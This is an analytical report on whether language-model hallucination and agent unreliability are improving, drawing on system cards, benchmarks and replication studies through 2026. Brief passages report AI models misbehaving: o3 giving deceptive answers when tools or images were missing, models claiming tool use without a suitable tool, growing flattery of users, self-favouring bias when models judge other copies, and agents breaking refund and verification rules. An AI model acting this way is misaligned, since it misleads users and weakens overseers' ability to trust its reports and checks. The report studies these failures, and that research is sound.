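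*PhantomBench* (2026) tests models with questions about terms and entities that do not exist. Reasoning models hallucinated more than non-reasoning ones, but more reasoning did not raise the rate. OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B did better at its medium reasoning setting than at its low one. The most likely cause of the higher rate is therefore how developers train reasoning models. The evidence is not entirely clear, because GPT-OSS-20B often exceeded its length limit at the higher settings.

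Reasoning itself probably does add some errors on certain tasks. *More Thinking, Less Seeing?* (2025) compared eight models that reason about images with the models they were built from, and found more hallucination in all eight. The paper attributes this to reasoning, but the models also differed in their training, so that conclusion is too strong. A result by Yin and colleagues, described in *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026), is stronger evidence. They gave models requests for which no suitable tool was available and checked whether the models used a tool anyway. Reinforcement learning made this more common even when the training consisted only of math problems, which fits the reward explanation. But switching reasoning on through the prompt also made it more common, and a prompt does not change what a model was rewarded for.

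### What happened in OpenAI's later models

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, less than four months after o3. It tested the new models on prompts representative of real ChatGPT use, with web browsing on, and had another model check the factual claims. GPT-4o and gpt-5-main are not reasoning models. The figures are from OpenAI's chart.

| ChatGPT prompts | GPT-4o | o3 | gpt-5-main | gpt-5-thinking |
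|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims with an error | 12.9% | 12.7% | 9.6% | 4.5% |
| Responses with a major error | 20.6% | 22.0% | 11.6% | 4.8% |
| Correct claims per response | 6.8 | 7.7 | 5.9 | 7.2 |

The reasoning model now had by far the lowest error rate, without saying much less. Even o3 was about as accurate as GPT-4o on these prompts, which suggests that PersonQA had exaggerated the practical difference between them. OpenAI found that, with browsing turned off, gpt-5-thinking made less than a fifth as many factual errors as o3 on open-ended questions. On SimpleQA, however, the share of wrong answers only fell from 46% for o3 to 40% for gpt-5-thinking. The automated checker agreed with human reviewers on only 75% of claims.

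OpenAI changed its training for gpt-5-thinking by giving the model tasks that it could not complete, for example with a browsing tool that returned only error codes, and rewarding it for admitting this. When OpenAI tested models with broken browsing tools, deceptive responses fell from 61% for o3 to 11% for gpt-5-thinking. When it removed the images from questions about images, deceptive responses fell from 87% to 9%. Both tests closely resemble the training. On AbstentionBench, a broader test of questions that a model should decline, gpt-5-thinking abstained correctly in 53% of cases, compared with 44% for o3. OpenAI changed many other things between the two models, so these figures cannot isolate the effect of the reward, but the pattern is what one would expect if the training helped mostly in situations like the ones it covered.

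The record after GPT-5 is less complete. The news site Aigazine reported figures from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 system card, in which the share of incorrect claims rose from 1.1% for GPT-5 to 1.5% for GPT-5.1, then fell to 0.8% for GPT-5.2. These figures are on a different scale from those above. The baseline safety tests in OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) do not include one for hallucination.

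OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that, on conversations in which users had flagged a factual error, Astra made substantially fewer errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The improvement was largest when the models did little reasoning. In another test, OpenAI removed a search tool that the task required, and Sol failed to mention the missing tool ten times as often as Astra. The size of the overall improvement is uncertain. Fortune (2026) found that OpenAI first gave hallucination rates of 4.2% for Astra and 12.2% for Sol in its launch post, changed them to 2% and 9.4% within hours, and kept revising the metric afterwards. Astra's rate was much lower than Sol's in both sets of figures.

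OpenAI's hallucination results for GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra do not include PersonQA, so they cannot extend the original series of 16%, 33% and 48%. On the tests OpenAI did report, the rise in hallucination did not last.

### Reasoning models from other developers

*Are Reasoning Models Hallucinating More?* argues that the rise in hallucination was largely OpenAI's problem. If reasoning were the cause, other companies' reasoning models should have shown the rise too. On an independent leaderboard that asks questions a given text cannot answer, nearly all of OpenAI's models declined to answer less often and hallucinated more than the latest Gemini and Claude models. This was true even of GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, and o1, an earlier reasoning model, hallucinated less than o3. The post's inference that OpenAI had tuned its newer models to be overconfident is plausible, but it has no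 direct evidence about the training.

Yao and colleagues compared 12 reasoning models, all from other developers, with non-reasoning counterparts. The results depended on the training recipe:

- Four models had learned from worked examples and then through reinforcement learning. All four became more accurate on both SimpleQA and another factual test, TriviaQA. DeepSeek-R1, for example, scored 28.5% on SimpleQA, up from 23.8% for DeepSeek-V3.
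- Three had only reinforcement learning, and all of them got worse on TriviaQA. MiMo-7B-RL-Zero fell from 45.4% to 15.5%.
- Five had only learned to imitate reasoning, mostly from the output of stronger models. Their average accuracy across the two tests fell by between 0.4 and 9.6 points.

These figures reveal less about hallucination than the paper's title suggests, because they measure accuracy and do not separate wrong answers from abstentions. By accuracy, o3 also improved on o1. Yao and colleagues used models that other people had trained with different data and rewards, so they cannot tell which part of the training mattered. Their results do rule out the claim that teaching a model to reason always makes it worse at facts. The problem was not limited to OpenAI's models. Yu and colleagues cite tests in which the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B hallucinated more in long answers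 than selected counterparts.

Yu and colleagues reviewed 58 sources and found none showing that a single change, with everything else held equal, improved a model's reasoning and made it less reliable on facts. They rate the evidence that rewards favor answering over abstaining as stronger than the evidence that unchecked mistakes pile up during reasoning, which they call limited or mixed. The missing experiment would train several copies of one model, changing only the rewards, and measure errors and abstentions on the same questions.

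Until someone runs that experiment on a large model, the best explanation for most of the 2025 rise in hallucination is what training rewarded. o3 gave more wrong answers and abstained far less often, small-scale experiments produce and reverse the same drop in abstention by changing the reward, and OpenAI's next major reasoning model made far fewer errors while still reasoning. Only OpenAI knows how it rewarded o3. Whatever the cause, the error rate on ordinary ChatGPT prompts fell by about two-thirds in under four months, so it had not reached a lower limit, and a setback that brief is too short to change most AI timelines.

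## Factual question tests and their trend across model releases

Most of the figures for OpenAI's models come from OpenAI, and any company can choose which tests it publishes. It is easier to tell whether newer models state fewer falsehoods when someone outside the labs asks them all the same questions. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis has done this since November 2025 with AA-Omniscience. Some of the strongest models at its launch answered 31% to 49% of the questions wrongly. The top-scoring model of late 2026 answers about 5% wrongly, though much of that drop comes from declining to answer.

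### How AA-Omniscience works

A language model writes the questions from authoritative sources, such as official documentation. The questions cover 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. Each has a short, exact answer. One asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The model revises or discards ambiguous questions. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" became a question about a Privy Council case decided in 2020. The model also tests the questions on models from many labs to make sure the final set is hard.

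The models under test get no search tool and no documents. Their instructions tell them to answer only if they are confident, and that abstaining is better than being wrong. Another model then sorts the responses into correct, partly correct, incorrect and not attempted. For the coal coke question, 24.8 is correct, 25 is partly correct and 28.0 is wrong. The main score is

net score = 100 × (right answers − wrong answers) ÷ all questions

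which is the accuracy minus the error rate, in percentage points. Anyone who has the net score and the accuracy can therefore get the error rate by subtraction.

At launch, only three of the 36 models scored above zero. Jackson and colleagues point out that a program declining every question would have come fourth. Even the most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions, and the next most cautious attempted 65%.

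### A year of results

The first two rows below are launch results. GPT-5.5's accuracy, the highest at the time, comes from a leaderboard that Artificial Analysis published earlier in 2026. Its conditional hallucination rate comes from arrowtsx.dev's blog post *Bigger models are not the way* (2026), which cites the same leaderboard. The last two rows are from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the page for a revised question set that the company introduced in October 2026. Any figures missing from the sources are calculated from the ones they give. The last column leaves out partly correct answers.

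| | Right | Wrong | Conditional hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 81% | 56% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 49% | 46% |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 57% | 37% | 86% | 39% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max), v1.1 | 68% | 22% | 69% | 24% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high), v1.1 | 59% | 5% | 11% | 7% |

From GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, the conditional rate rose while the number of wrong answers fell by a quarter. Both models guessed at more than four-fifths of the questions they could not get right, but GPT-5.5 had fewer of those questions left. The conditional rate only measures what a model does when it lacks the right answer, so learning more facts does not by itself lower the rate. The rate may even rise as a model improves, if the remaining questions are mostly ones where the model has learned a wrong answer and has no information suggesting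 it is wrong.

The blog post reports conditional rates of 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 28% for GLM-5.2, a model about half the size, and concludes that the industry should stop building bigger models because they never learned to say "I don't know". The figures show that DeepSeek V4 Pro almost never abstained. The post overlooks that they don't show how often either model was wrong, which also depends on how many questions each answered correctly. One pair of models from different companies is also weak evidence about the effect of size.

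Gemini 4 Carbon's figures are more informative about a possible error floor. Its net score is 54 and its conditional rate is 11%. If it is right on c% of the questions and wrong on w%, then c − w = 54 and w = 0.11 × (100 − c), which gives 59% right and just under 5% wrong. It is about as accurate as GPT-5.5 but gives about an eighth as many wrong answers. Models with similar knowledge can therefore have very different error rates, which suggests that a lack of knowledge does not force a model to state falsehoods. Most of GPT-5.5's errors were guesses that it could have declined to make.

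The two models answered different versions of the test, but this probably doesn't explain the gap, because Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy and most models score lower on v1.1 than they did before. Leaked questions are also an unlikely explanation, since net scores on the published and private questions differed by an average of 0.2 points across 86 models. However, differences of a few points between models mean little. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy as 14 points above Grok 4's 39%, or about 53%, while the later leaderboard listed it at 56%.

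The rate of progress, measured in nines of reliability, depends on what counts as a failure. If only wrong answers count, failures fell about tenfold from GPT-5 to Gemini 4 Carbon, a gain of one nine in little more than a year. Starting from the more cautious Claude 4.1 Opus, the drop is about sevenfold. If every question without a right answer counts, the lowest failure rate roughly halved, from 61% at launch to 32% for Claude Fable 5.1. At that pace, gaining a nine would take about three and a half years. One year of results on one test is too little to extrapolate from, but the two rates show how people can look at the same models and disagree about how fast reliability is improving.

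### Scoring better by answering less

Abstaining is the easiest way to lower a hallucination score without making a model more useful. Before the October revision, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest conditional rate on Jackson and colleagues' leaderboard, at 1%. This tiny model must have declined nearly every question it could not answer. GPT-6 Astra, which had the highest net score at the time (44), did not have one of the three lowest conditional rates.

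Claude 4.5 Haiku is a less extreme case. At launch its conditional rate was 26%, far below GPT-5's 81%. But it answered 16% of the questions correctly and 22% incorrectly, and abstained or gave a partial answer on the rest, so more of its full answers were wrong than right. Jackson and colleagues suggest that cautious models like this suit work with tools, because they can pass a question to a search engine when they lack the answer. That is a reasonable use, but the knowledge then comes from the search engine rather than the model.

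The lowest rate on v1.1 is 4%, for another version of Gemini 4 called Argon. Argon's net score is not in the top three, so it is at most 46, which means Argon got fewer than half of the questions right. Carbon has a higher conditional rate but is very likely the more useful of the two.

It is harder to say whether Carbon is more useful than Claude Fable 5.1. Out of every 100 questions, Fable 5.1 gets 9 more right than Carbon and 17 more wrong, so it is more useful only if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right answer does good. This could be true for someone brainstorming who will check everything anyway. In unattended work, a wrong answer usually does much more harm than that, because later steps build on it. Abstaining is also a problem there. Carbon gives neither a right nor a wrong answer to more than a third of the questions, and an agent has to stop its task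 unless it can look those facts up or ask a person.

Developers now have a little more reason to care about this balance. In the latest version of its Intelligence Index, a composite ranking of models, Artificial Analysis (2026) gives 10% of the weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to avoiding hallucination on the same test. Under this weighting, a guess raises the overall score of a model with Carbon's results only if the guess is more than about 58% likely to be right.

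### Long conversations with sources to check

Short questions are easy to grade, but people mostly use chatbots for longer answers, often over several exchanges. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) tested models on this kind of use in *HalluHard*. They wrote or collected 950 opening questions about legal cases, academic research, medical guidelines and programming. Half of the research questions came from papers with more than 1,000 citations and half from obscure ones with 5 to 30. After each of the first two answers, another language model read the conversation and asked a natural follow-up, so each conversation had three rounds. Every question came with an instruction to cite sources for factual claims.

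An automated judge sampled five claims from each answer, searched for each claim's cited source and read the full text where it could, including PDFs. A claim counted as a hallucination if the source did not exist as described or did not support the claim. For programming, where citations are rare, the judge marked a whole response as a hallucination if it contained an invented package, import or function.

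| Hallucination rate | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2-thinking | GPT-5.2-thinking with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 45% | 33% | 34% | 36% |
| Research questions | 84% | 30% | 75% | 53% |
| Medical guidelines | 86% | 29% | 74% | 49% |
| Programming | 26% | 29% | 32% | 16% |
| Average | 60% | 30% | 54% | 38% |

These rates are much higher than the ones OpenAI reported for ordinary ChatGPT prompts, partly because a true statement with the wrong source counts as a hallucination here. The 60% average for Claude Opus 4.5 therefore does not mean that 60% of its statements were false. Without search, a model also has to cite papers and guidelines from memory, which few human experts could do reliably.

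With search, which is closer to real use, both models gave far fewer bad references but still sometimes misreported what was in the real papers they found. On research questions, search cut the share of claims with a bad reference from 39% to 7% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 28% to 6% for GPT-5.2-thinking. The share of claims that their sources didn't support fell from 84% to 30% for Claude, but only from 74% to 52% for GPT-5.2-thinking.

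Fan and colleagues attribute part of this to the models' inability to open PDFs from the links they found. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, so the models were often describing papers they had not read in full. The two models also searched differently, with Claude citing more encyclopedias and GPT more research papers. Better tools could fix a good share of such errors, so the errors are weak evidence of a limit in the models themselves. Misreporting a source is still a serious weakness for research or legal work, and a user is unlikely to catch it without opening the source.

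Within each company's range, larger models did better. Without search or reasoning, the average hallucination rate was 85% for GPT-5-nano, 76% for GPT-5-mini and 72% for GPT-5, the opposite of what the blog post on model size would predict. Newer models also did better. GPT-5.2-thinking's rate was 54%, compared with 65% for GPT-5-thinking. On legal cases, turning on reasoning lowered GPT-5.2's rate from 46% to between 26% and 34%, though more reasoning did not help consistently. This fits the earlier evidence that reasoning was not the main cause of the 2025 rise.

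Hallucination also tended to increase as the conversation went on in the three subjects with citations. Between 3% and 20% of the incorrect references from the first round reappeared later, so the models were partly building on their own mistakes. In programming, the rate fell in later rounds, probably because the requests narrowed from building a whole program to fixing one function.

In a separate experiment, Fan and colleagues asked models 350 short questions about artworks and papers, some real but obscure and others invented. Models were more likely to abstain on the invented items and more likely to hallucinate about the obscure ones. Fan and colleagues suspect that models guess about obscure items because these, unlike invented ones, leave some trace in the training text. If so, tests with invented names overstate how well models recognize their ignorance of real but obscure subjects.

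### Why hard tests keep showing high error rates

HalluHard exists because models had nearly solved the older tests. With web search, GPT-5-thinking scored 95.1% on SimpleQA, where an estimated 3% of the questions are faulty. On LongFact, a test of long answers about well-documented topics, hallucination rates in the GPT-5 family had fallen to about 1% even without browsing. A test on which every model does well can't show which models are better, so researchers write harder questions, and the reported hallucination rate rises again.

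A test built only from questions that a model got wrong can be a misleading measure of how often models make mistakes. Suppose a model gets 1,000 of 20,000 questions wrong, an error rate of 5%, and researchers build a new test from those 1,000. The model's error rate on the new test is 100%. If its successor fails half of them and makes no other mistakes, its error rate is 2.5% on the original questions but 50% on the new test. If the researchers then drop the 500 questions it answered correctly, its error rate on the test returns to 100%. They could repeat this for years and report high error rates every time, even as the error rate on the original questions approached zero.

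AA-Omniscience is a milder case of the same thing, since its makers filter questions for difficulty and removed the saturated ones in October. Its error rates are for facts that experts know and models tend to miss, so they are weak evidence of how often a model is wrong in ordinary use. The selection can also make later models look better than they are, because some of the original failures were bad luck, and a new model would get some of those questions right even if it were no better overall.

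Flaws in a test can also create an apparent floor on error rates. If 3% of the reference answers are wrong, a perfect model scores about 97%. Reference answers also go out of date. *When Benchmarks Age*, by Jiang, Chang and Xu, gives the example of a benchmark that lists China as the most populous country, while modern models correctly answer India. Automated graders add noise too. HalluHard's judge agreed with human annotators on 88% of decisions about whether a source supported a claim, and the two annotators agreed with each other on 92.5%. Measurements this imprecise can show a drop in the error rate from 60% to 30%, but they could not distinguish a real floor at 2% from grading mistakes.

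### Fifty known weaknesses, tested again

Another way to look for a trend is to check whether documented weaknesses are still there. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) repeated the experiments behind 50 widely cited findings about language models. They tested 20 models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026, and fitted a trend to the size of each effect. They called a finding expired if a fifth or less of the original effect remained by the end of September 2026.

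| | Findings | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Expired | 22 (44%) | Miscounting letters, inventing citations, giving up a correct answer when challenged |
| Weakened | 17 (34%) | Hallucinating in niche subjects, inventing software packages, failing at questions that combine two facts |
| Persisted | 8 (16%) | Mostly matters of preference and judgment |
| Strengthened | 3 (6%) | Praise that follows the user's preference, favoring a model's own output when judging, uneven "random" numbers |

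Invented citations are the clearest example. In 2023, Walters and Wilder asked ChatGPT for short literature reviews and found that 55% of the works it cited did not exist. Given the same prompts, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented one, though some other current models still do. In *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, the biostatistics blogger Turner (2026) interprets the results as showing that the best models' rate of invented citations is at or near zero. The problem persists in practice, however. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Yin (2026) conservatively estimates that 146,932 invented references appeared in papers in 2025.

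The best models have almost stopped inventing references, which is good evidence against treating a high error rate in one generation as a permanent limit. Turner adds that academic publishing makes this mistake easy. For example, one April 2026 paper drew conclusions about generative AI in general from tests of GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

In *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, a Russian news report on the study, Губайловский gives the average lifetime of weaknesses that have since disappeared as about 16 months. The habit of overthinking simple arithmetic lasted about six weeks, and a stereotype about Black women lasted more than three years. The average excludes weaknesses that persist, so it doesn't predict how long any given weakness will last. About 60% of the weaknesses were still noticeable two years after publication, according to the same report. Well-known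 weaknesses may fade faster than obscure ones, since developers know about them and can train against them.

Hallucination in niche subjects is one of the findings that weakened without disappearing, which matches the HalluHard results. More than a fifth of the original effect remained in September 2026. A forecaster could reasonably take this as a sign that work depending on obscure facts will be delayed, but a fixed floor on hallucination would have kept the effect from shrinking.

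A model can praise whatever the user seems to prefer without lacking any knowledge, so better recall would not fix this. Queen and Zou found this habit getting worse even as models became less likely to abandon a correct answer under pressure, so "flattery" covers at least two separate habits. Models also increasingly favor their own output. This could matter more for unattended work, because the bias makes a model too lenient when developers use it to check another copy's answers.

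## Tests that repeat the same easy task many times

In a factual test, a model usually gets each question once. If it answers wrongly, it may be unable to answer correctly, or it may have slipped on that attempt. Repeating the task helps to distinguish these cases. Two studies from 2026 did this, one with questions that most people can answer and the other with agents that browse the web or handle airline bookings.

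### Four versions of a question, four attempts at each

Google DeepMind released a test called Humanity's First Exam on 24 November 2026. Its name plays on Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test of expert knowledge. *Humanity's First Exam* has 544 short prompts that test skills such as counting, simple arithmetic and following formatting rules (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). One shows a neon sign and asks for the color of the third letter of each word. Another shows coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The models cannot search the web or run code.

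The prompts come in 136 families of four, each with a seed question and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic. The main measure, family pass^4, extends pass^k from a single prompt to a whole family. A model makes four attempts at each prompt, and the family counts only if all 16 answers are right (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

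DeepMind collected six answers to each prompt. The usual estimate of pass^4 from six answers is the chance that four of them, drawn at random, are all correct. If one of the six is wrong, only 5 of the 15 possible sets of four avoid it, so the prompt's score drops to one third. The best published score, 92.4%, suggests that DeepMind did something like this, because it does not correspond to a whole number of families out of 136.

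Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models. Their stricter measure, family pass^4, separates models that score almost the same on a single attempt. The top five got 96% to 98% of answers right on one attempt, but their family pass^4 scores ranged from 92.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 80.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon, with an average of 85.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the weakest model scored 18.6%.

### What independent errors would predict

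Any model that makes some errors will score lower when it needs 16 right answers, so a drop from 98% to 92% does not necessarily show erratic behavior. It is more useful to compare the 92% with the scores that a given error rate would produce under different assumptions.

If every answer had the same independent chance of being right, Astra's single-attempt accuracy of 97.8% would give it about a 70% chance (0.978^16) of getting 16 answers right. If Astra instead always failed the same prompts and never failed any others, its 2.2% error rate would come from 12 of the 544 prompts. If each of those were in a different family, Astra would lose 12 of the 136 families and score 91%.

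| | One attempt | Family pass^4 if errors were independent | Family pass^4 if the same prompts always failed, each in a different family | Actual family pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 70% | 91% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 96–97% | 52–61% | 84–88% | 80.5% |

Both models did far better than they would have if their errors were independent, so their errors must cluster on a few prompts or families. Astra's score is slightly above the figure in the fourth column, so some of the prompts it fails share a family. On this measure alone, nearly all of its errors could come from about a dozen prompts that it gets wrong every time.

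Carbon's score is too low for all its errors to come from prompts it always fails. If they did, it would have scored at least 84%, even with each of those prompts in a separate family. Some of its errors must therefore be intermittent. A prompt that a model answers correctly half the time has only a one-in-16 chance of four right answers in a row, so on a strict measure it lowers the score almost as much as a prompt the model never gets right.

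Kelly and colleagues also report family pass@4, the share of families a model solves at least once, and treat it as the ceiling on what the model can do. The top five models all reach 100%, which suggests that they have the necessary abilities but apply them inconsistently. However, family pass@4 is a lenient measure, which weakens this evidence. In a comparison of 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, every model scored at least 98.5% on it, including one that scored 18.6% on family pass^4. Results for each prompt would show much more clearly which errors a model makes occasionally and which it makes every time.

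### Questions that a model had already missed

The best models' error rates of 2% to 4% come from questions chosen partly because they had caused errors, so the rates don't measure how often these models get easy questions wrong in general. Kelly and colleagues used failures that people had shared on social media to choose which skills to test. They then wrote new seed questions and ran each one four times on five models: GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7. They kept a seed only if at least one of those 20 runs produced an error and reviewers agreed that the question was simple, that people could answer it without expertise, and that a failure by a leading model would look absurd.

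The filter can greatly increase the measured error rate. If all five models answer a question correctly 99.9% of the time, it has about a 2% chance of producing an error in 20 runs. If they answer it correctly 90% of the time, the chance is 88%. Suppose researchers wrote 10,000 easy questions, 9,900 of the first kind and 100 of the second. The models' error rate on all of them would be 0.2%. The filter would keep about 196 questions of the first kind and 88 of the second, and the error rate on those would be 3.2%.

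These numbers are invented, but they show that a model could have an error rate like the one on the exam and still make mistakes many times less often on easy questions in general. The real distortion is hard to estimate, but it is probably largest for the five models used for the filtering, because some of their errors happened by chance and would not recur. Astra and Carbon were not among the five, though newer models from the same companies may share their predecessors' weaknesses. The filter was applied to the seeds, which make up a quarter of the prompts, and the rest are variants of those seeds.

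The questions aren't perfectly easy for people either. Faisal reports that at least three of four human raters answered each seed in the final set correctly, and that the raters averaged 90.8% on a single attempt. Astra's 97.8% is higher, although it covers the variants as well as the seeds. Nobody tested the raters on 16 questions per family and gave credit only when all 16 answers were right, so there is no human score to compare with 92.4%. People would surely fail some families through carelessness. But they can also look again when an answer matters, so a timed or casual attempt is a poor guide to how reliable a careful person would be.

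### Errors with pictures

Across the 18 models, 73% of wrong answers were failures of visual perception. These included misjudging a position, direction or path in an image (31% of wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%) (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*).

Part of this reflects the mix of questions, since 316 of the 544 prompts (58%) include an image. These prompts account for at least 73% of the errors, so their error rate was at least roughly twice that of text-only prompts. Extra reasoning also helped much less with images than with text and symbols.

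This makes the exam's results more relevant to timelines for some kinds of work than for others. Agents that operate software by looking at the screen, read charts or control robots depend on the skills that models failed at most often, while agents that edit code or reconcile accounts mostly handle text. If Astra's errors divide between images and text in the same proportions as the errors of all 18 models, its error rate on the text-only prompts is at most about 1.4%, even though those prompts went through a filter that favored failures.

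Rojas warns that a model with 96% to 98% accuracy on one attempt can still fail most multi-step tasks if small errors compound. The arithmetic is right, since an agent with 97% accuracy per step would fail more than half of all 23-step tasks. But the exam's error rate is a poor estimate of the error rate per step in real work, because the exam used single questions that the researchers chose because models miss them, and the models had no tools to check their answers.

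### Twelve measures of an agent

An agent can be unreliable in more ways than a model answering one question. It might complete a task today and fail at it tomorrow, fail because a customer phrased a request differently, be wrong without any sign of doubt, or do damage when it fails. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University took these four concerns from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and turned them into 12 measures.

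Each of the 15 models attempted every task in two benchmarks five times. τ-bench simulates customer service for an airline. An agent talks with a customer over several exchanges, looks up records, and changes bookings or issues refunds within the company's rules. Only the 26 tasks without known errors counted. GAIA has 165 tasks for a general assistant, from simple lookups to problems that require web browsing, files and several tools.

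The researchers set the models' temperature to zero where they could, which makes a model pick its most probable next word instead of picking partly at random. Runs still differed, because tiny rounding differences in the hardware can change an early word and, with it, the steps the agent takes afterward. Reasoning models don't offer this setting, so the researchers ran them with their defaults.

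| | How the researchers measured it | Change across releases |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Repeat each task and compare the outcomes, actions and resources used | Little |
| Robustness | Add tool faults, change data formats or reword the instructions, then divide the new accuracy by the normal accuracy | Already high for faults and formats; modest gains on rewording in the latest models |
| Predictability | Have the agent rate its own confidence after each task and compare this with the result | Clear gains in calibration; mixed results on telling successes from failures |
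| Safety | Have a language model look for broken rules and grade their severity | Far fewer violations |

The formula for outcome consistency is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. With five runs per task, a task scores 1 for five successes or none, 0.36 for four and 0.04 for three.

Suppose an agent attempts three tasks five times each and succeeds five, four and zero times. Its accuracy is 9 out of 15, or 60%, and its outcome consistency is the average of 1, 0.36 and 1, or 0.79. Its successor does equally well on the first two tasks but succeeds four times on the third. Accuracy rises to 87%, but consistency falls to 0.57. A customer would still prefer the successor because it does at least as well on every task.

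### What improved and what barely did

Calibration improved noticeably in recent models, and Claude models did especially well. Faulty answer keys can distort this measure, which is one reason to leave out the flawed tasks. Calibration was much better on the 26 sound airline tasks than on the full set, because an agent that confidently solves a task looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong.

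Recent models also broke far fewer rules on *τ-bench*, and the most capable model from each company had the best record. The rules required agents to verify a customer's identity, charge or refund the right amount, refuse unauthorized changes and resist attempts to get around company policy. Wrong amounts were the most common violation in every model. Most violations were of low or moderate severity, but the rare severe ones would still be expensive for a business that processes thousands of refunds.

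Outcome consistency stayed low. Agents tended to choose similar types of action in each run but in a different order, and their use of computing resources varied considerably, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways, which makes their runs more varied. The scoring formula may also explain some of this, because a small model that fails a task every time gets a perfect consistency score on that task.

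Most agents coped well when the researchers made tools fail at random or renamed fields in the data, but many did worse when they reworded the instructions without changing the meaning. The latest models handled this modestly better.

The most worrying results for unattended work are probably those on how well models distinguish their successes from their failures, because an agent that cannot detect its own failures has no good way to decide when to call a person. On *τ-bench*, newer models were generally better at giving higher confidence to the tasks they had completed. On GAIA they showed no clear improvement, and some of the most recent models were worse. However, the GAIA result covers all 165 tasks in the standard set, and any mistakes in the answer key could have distorted it, as they did for the full set of airline tasks.

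### Whether reliability has reached a plateau

Rabanser and colleagues call the trend an industry-wide plateau because overall reliability rose only slightly over 24 months and the leading companies' models scored about the same. They found moderate gains on *τ-bench* and almost none on GAIA. Whether this is a plateau in the everyday sense depends on what the overall score includes.

The score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Consistency is itself the average of three parts, so whether an agent gets the same outcome each time makes up only a ninth of the total. Another two-ninths depend on whether it takes the same actions and uses similar resources. Those two measures are useful to an auditor or someone planning a budget, but they lower the score of an agent that always finishes the job in slightly different ways. For example, if the resources a task uses typically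 vary by half their average, the formula for resources gives 0.61 even when every run succeeds.

Another two-ninths of the overall score measures robustness to tool faults and changed formats, where most models were already near the top and had little room to improve. The score excludes safety, one of the areas with the clearest gains. The researchers had a good reason to leave it out, since an average could hide a rare catastrophe, but the flat line for the overall score therefore omits some of the progress they found.

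The measures also depend on accuracy more than the researchers intended. The overall score includes predictability, measured by the Brier score, which here is one minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome. For an agent that always claims 100% confidence, this equals its accuracy. Succeeding more often can therefore raise the overall score through predictability but lower it through outcome consistency, as in the three-task example. This makes a small rise in the overall score hard to interpret.

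One objection to measuring reliability separately from capability is that agents would become reliable anyway if they became capable enough. Rabanser and colleagues discuss this in an appendix, and their general case for separate measures is that a highly capable system can be unreliable while a less capable one is dependable within its limits. That is true at middling levels of accuracy, but the objection is correct for outcome consistency when accuracy is close to 100%. An average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average, so an agent with overall accuracy a must have an outcome consistency of at least (2a − 1)². The minimum is 0.36 at 80% accuracy, 0.81 at 95% and 0.96 at 99%. Outcome consistency can therefore stay low permanently only if accuracy also stops well short of 100%.

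The objection is much less convincing when applied to predictability. An agent that fails once in 100 tasks may give no hint of which one it failed, so somebody would still have to check all 100. As accuracy improves, this checking finds fewer errors but is still necessary.

The study is also small for a claim about the whole industry. It uses two benchmarks, one with 26 tasks, and a single agent set-up for each (the software that gives a model its tools and instructions). Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that another set-up could produce quite different results. The newest models tested date from mid-2026, before GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4. The findings support the narrower claim that two years of rising accuracy did not make agents much more consistent from run to run, or reliably better at spotting their own failures on open-ended tasks.

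### Looking for a floor with repeated runs

Astra gets 2.2% of answers wrong on Humanity's First Exam, so any error floor common to all language models cannot be above about 2% on those prompts. The other 17 models have higher error rates, and the excess must have other causes. A lower floor could still exist.

The exam is too small to detect a very low failure rate. With 136 families, chance alone could move Astra's strict score by four or five points either way. If a later model passed every family, we could conclude only that its failure rate on families like these was probably below about 2%. That would be excellent for a chatbot but far short of the standards Rabanser and colleagues cite from other industries, such as aviation's target of no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

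More importantly, the exam's results so far come from one point in time. The 18 models include large and small ones, and the differences between them show that better models of the same period are more reliable. Evidence of a floor on the failure rate would be several generations of models from different companies settling at about the same rate on the same prompts. It would also matter which prompts they failed. Repeated failures on the same few prompts could come from errors in the answer key, which should be checked first, or from a skill that the models all find difficult. Random slips would be the likelier cause if the failed prompts changed from run to run.

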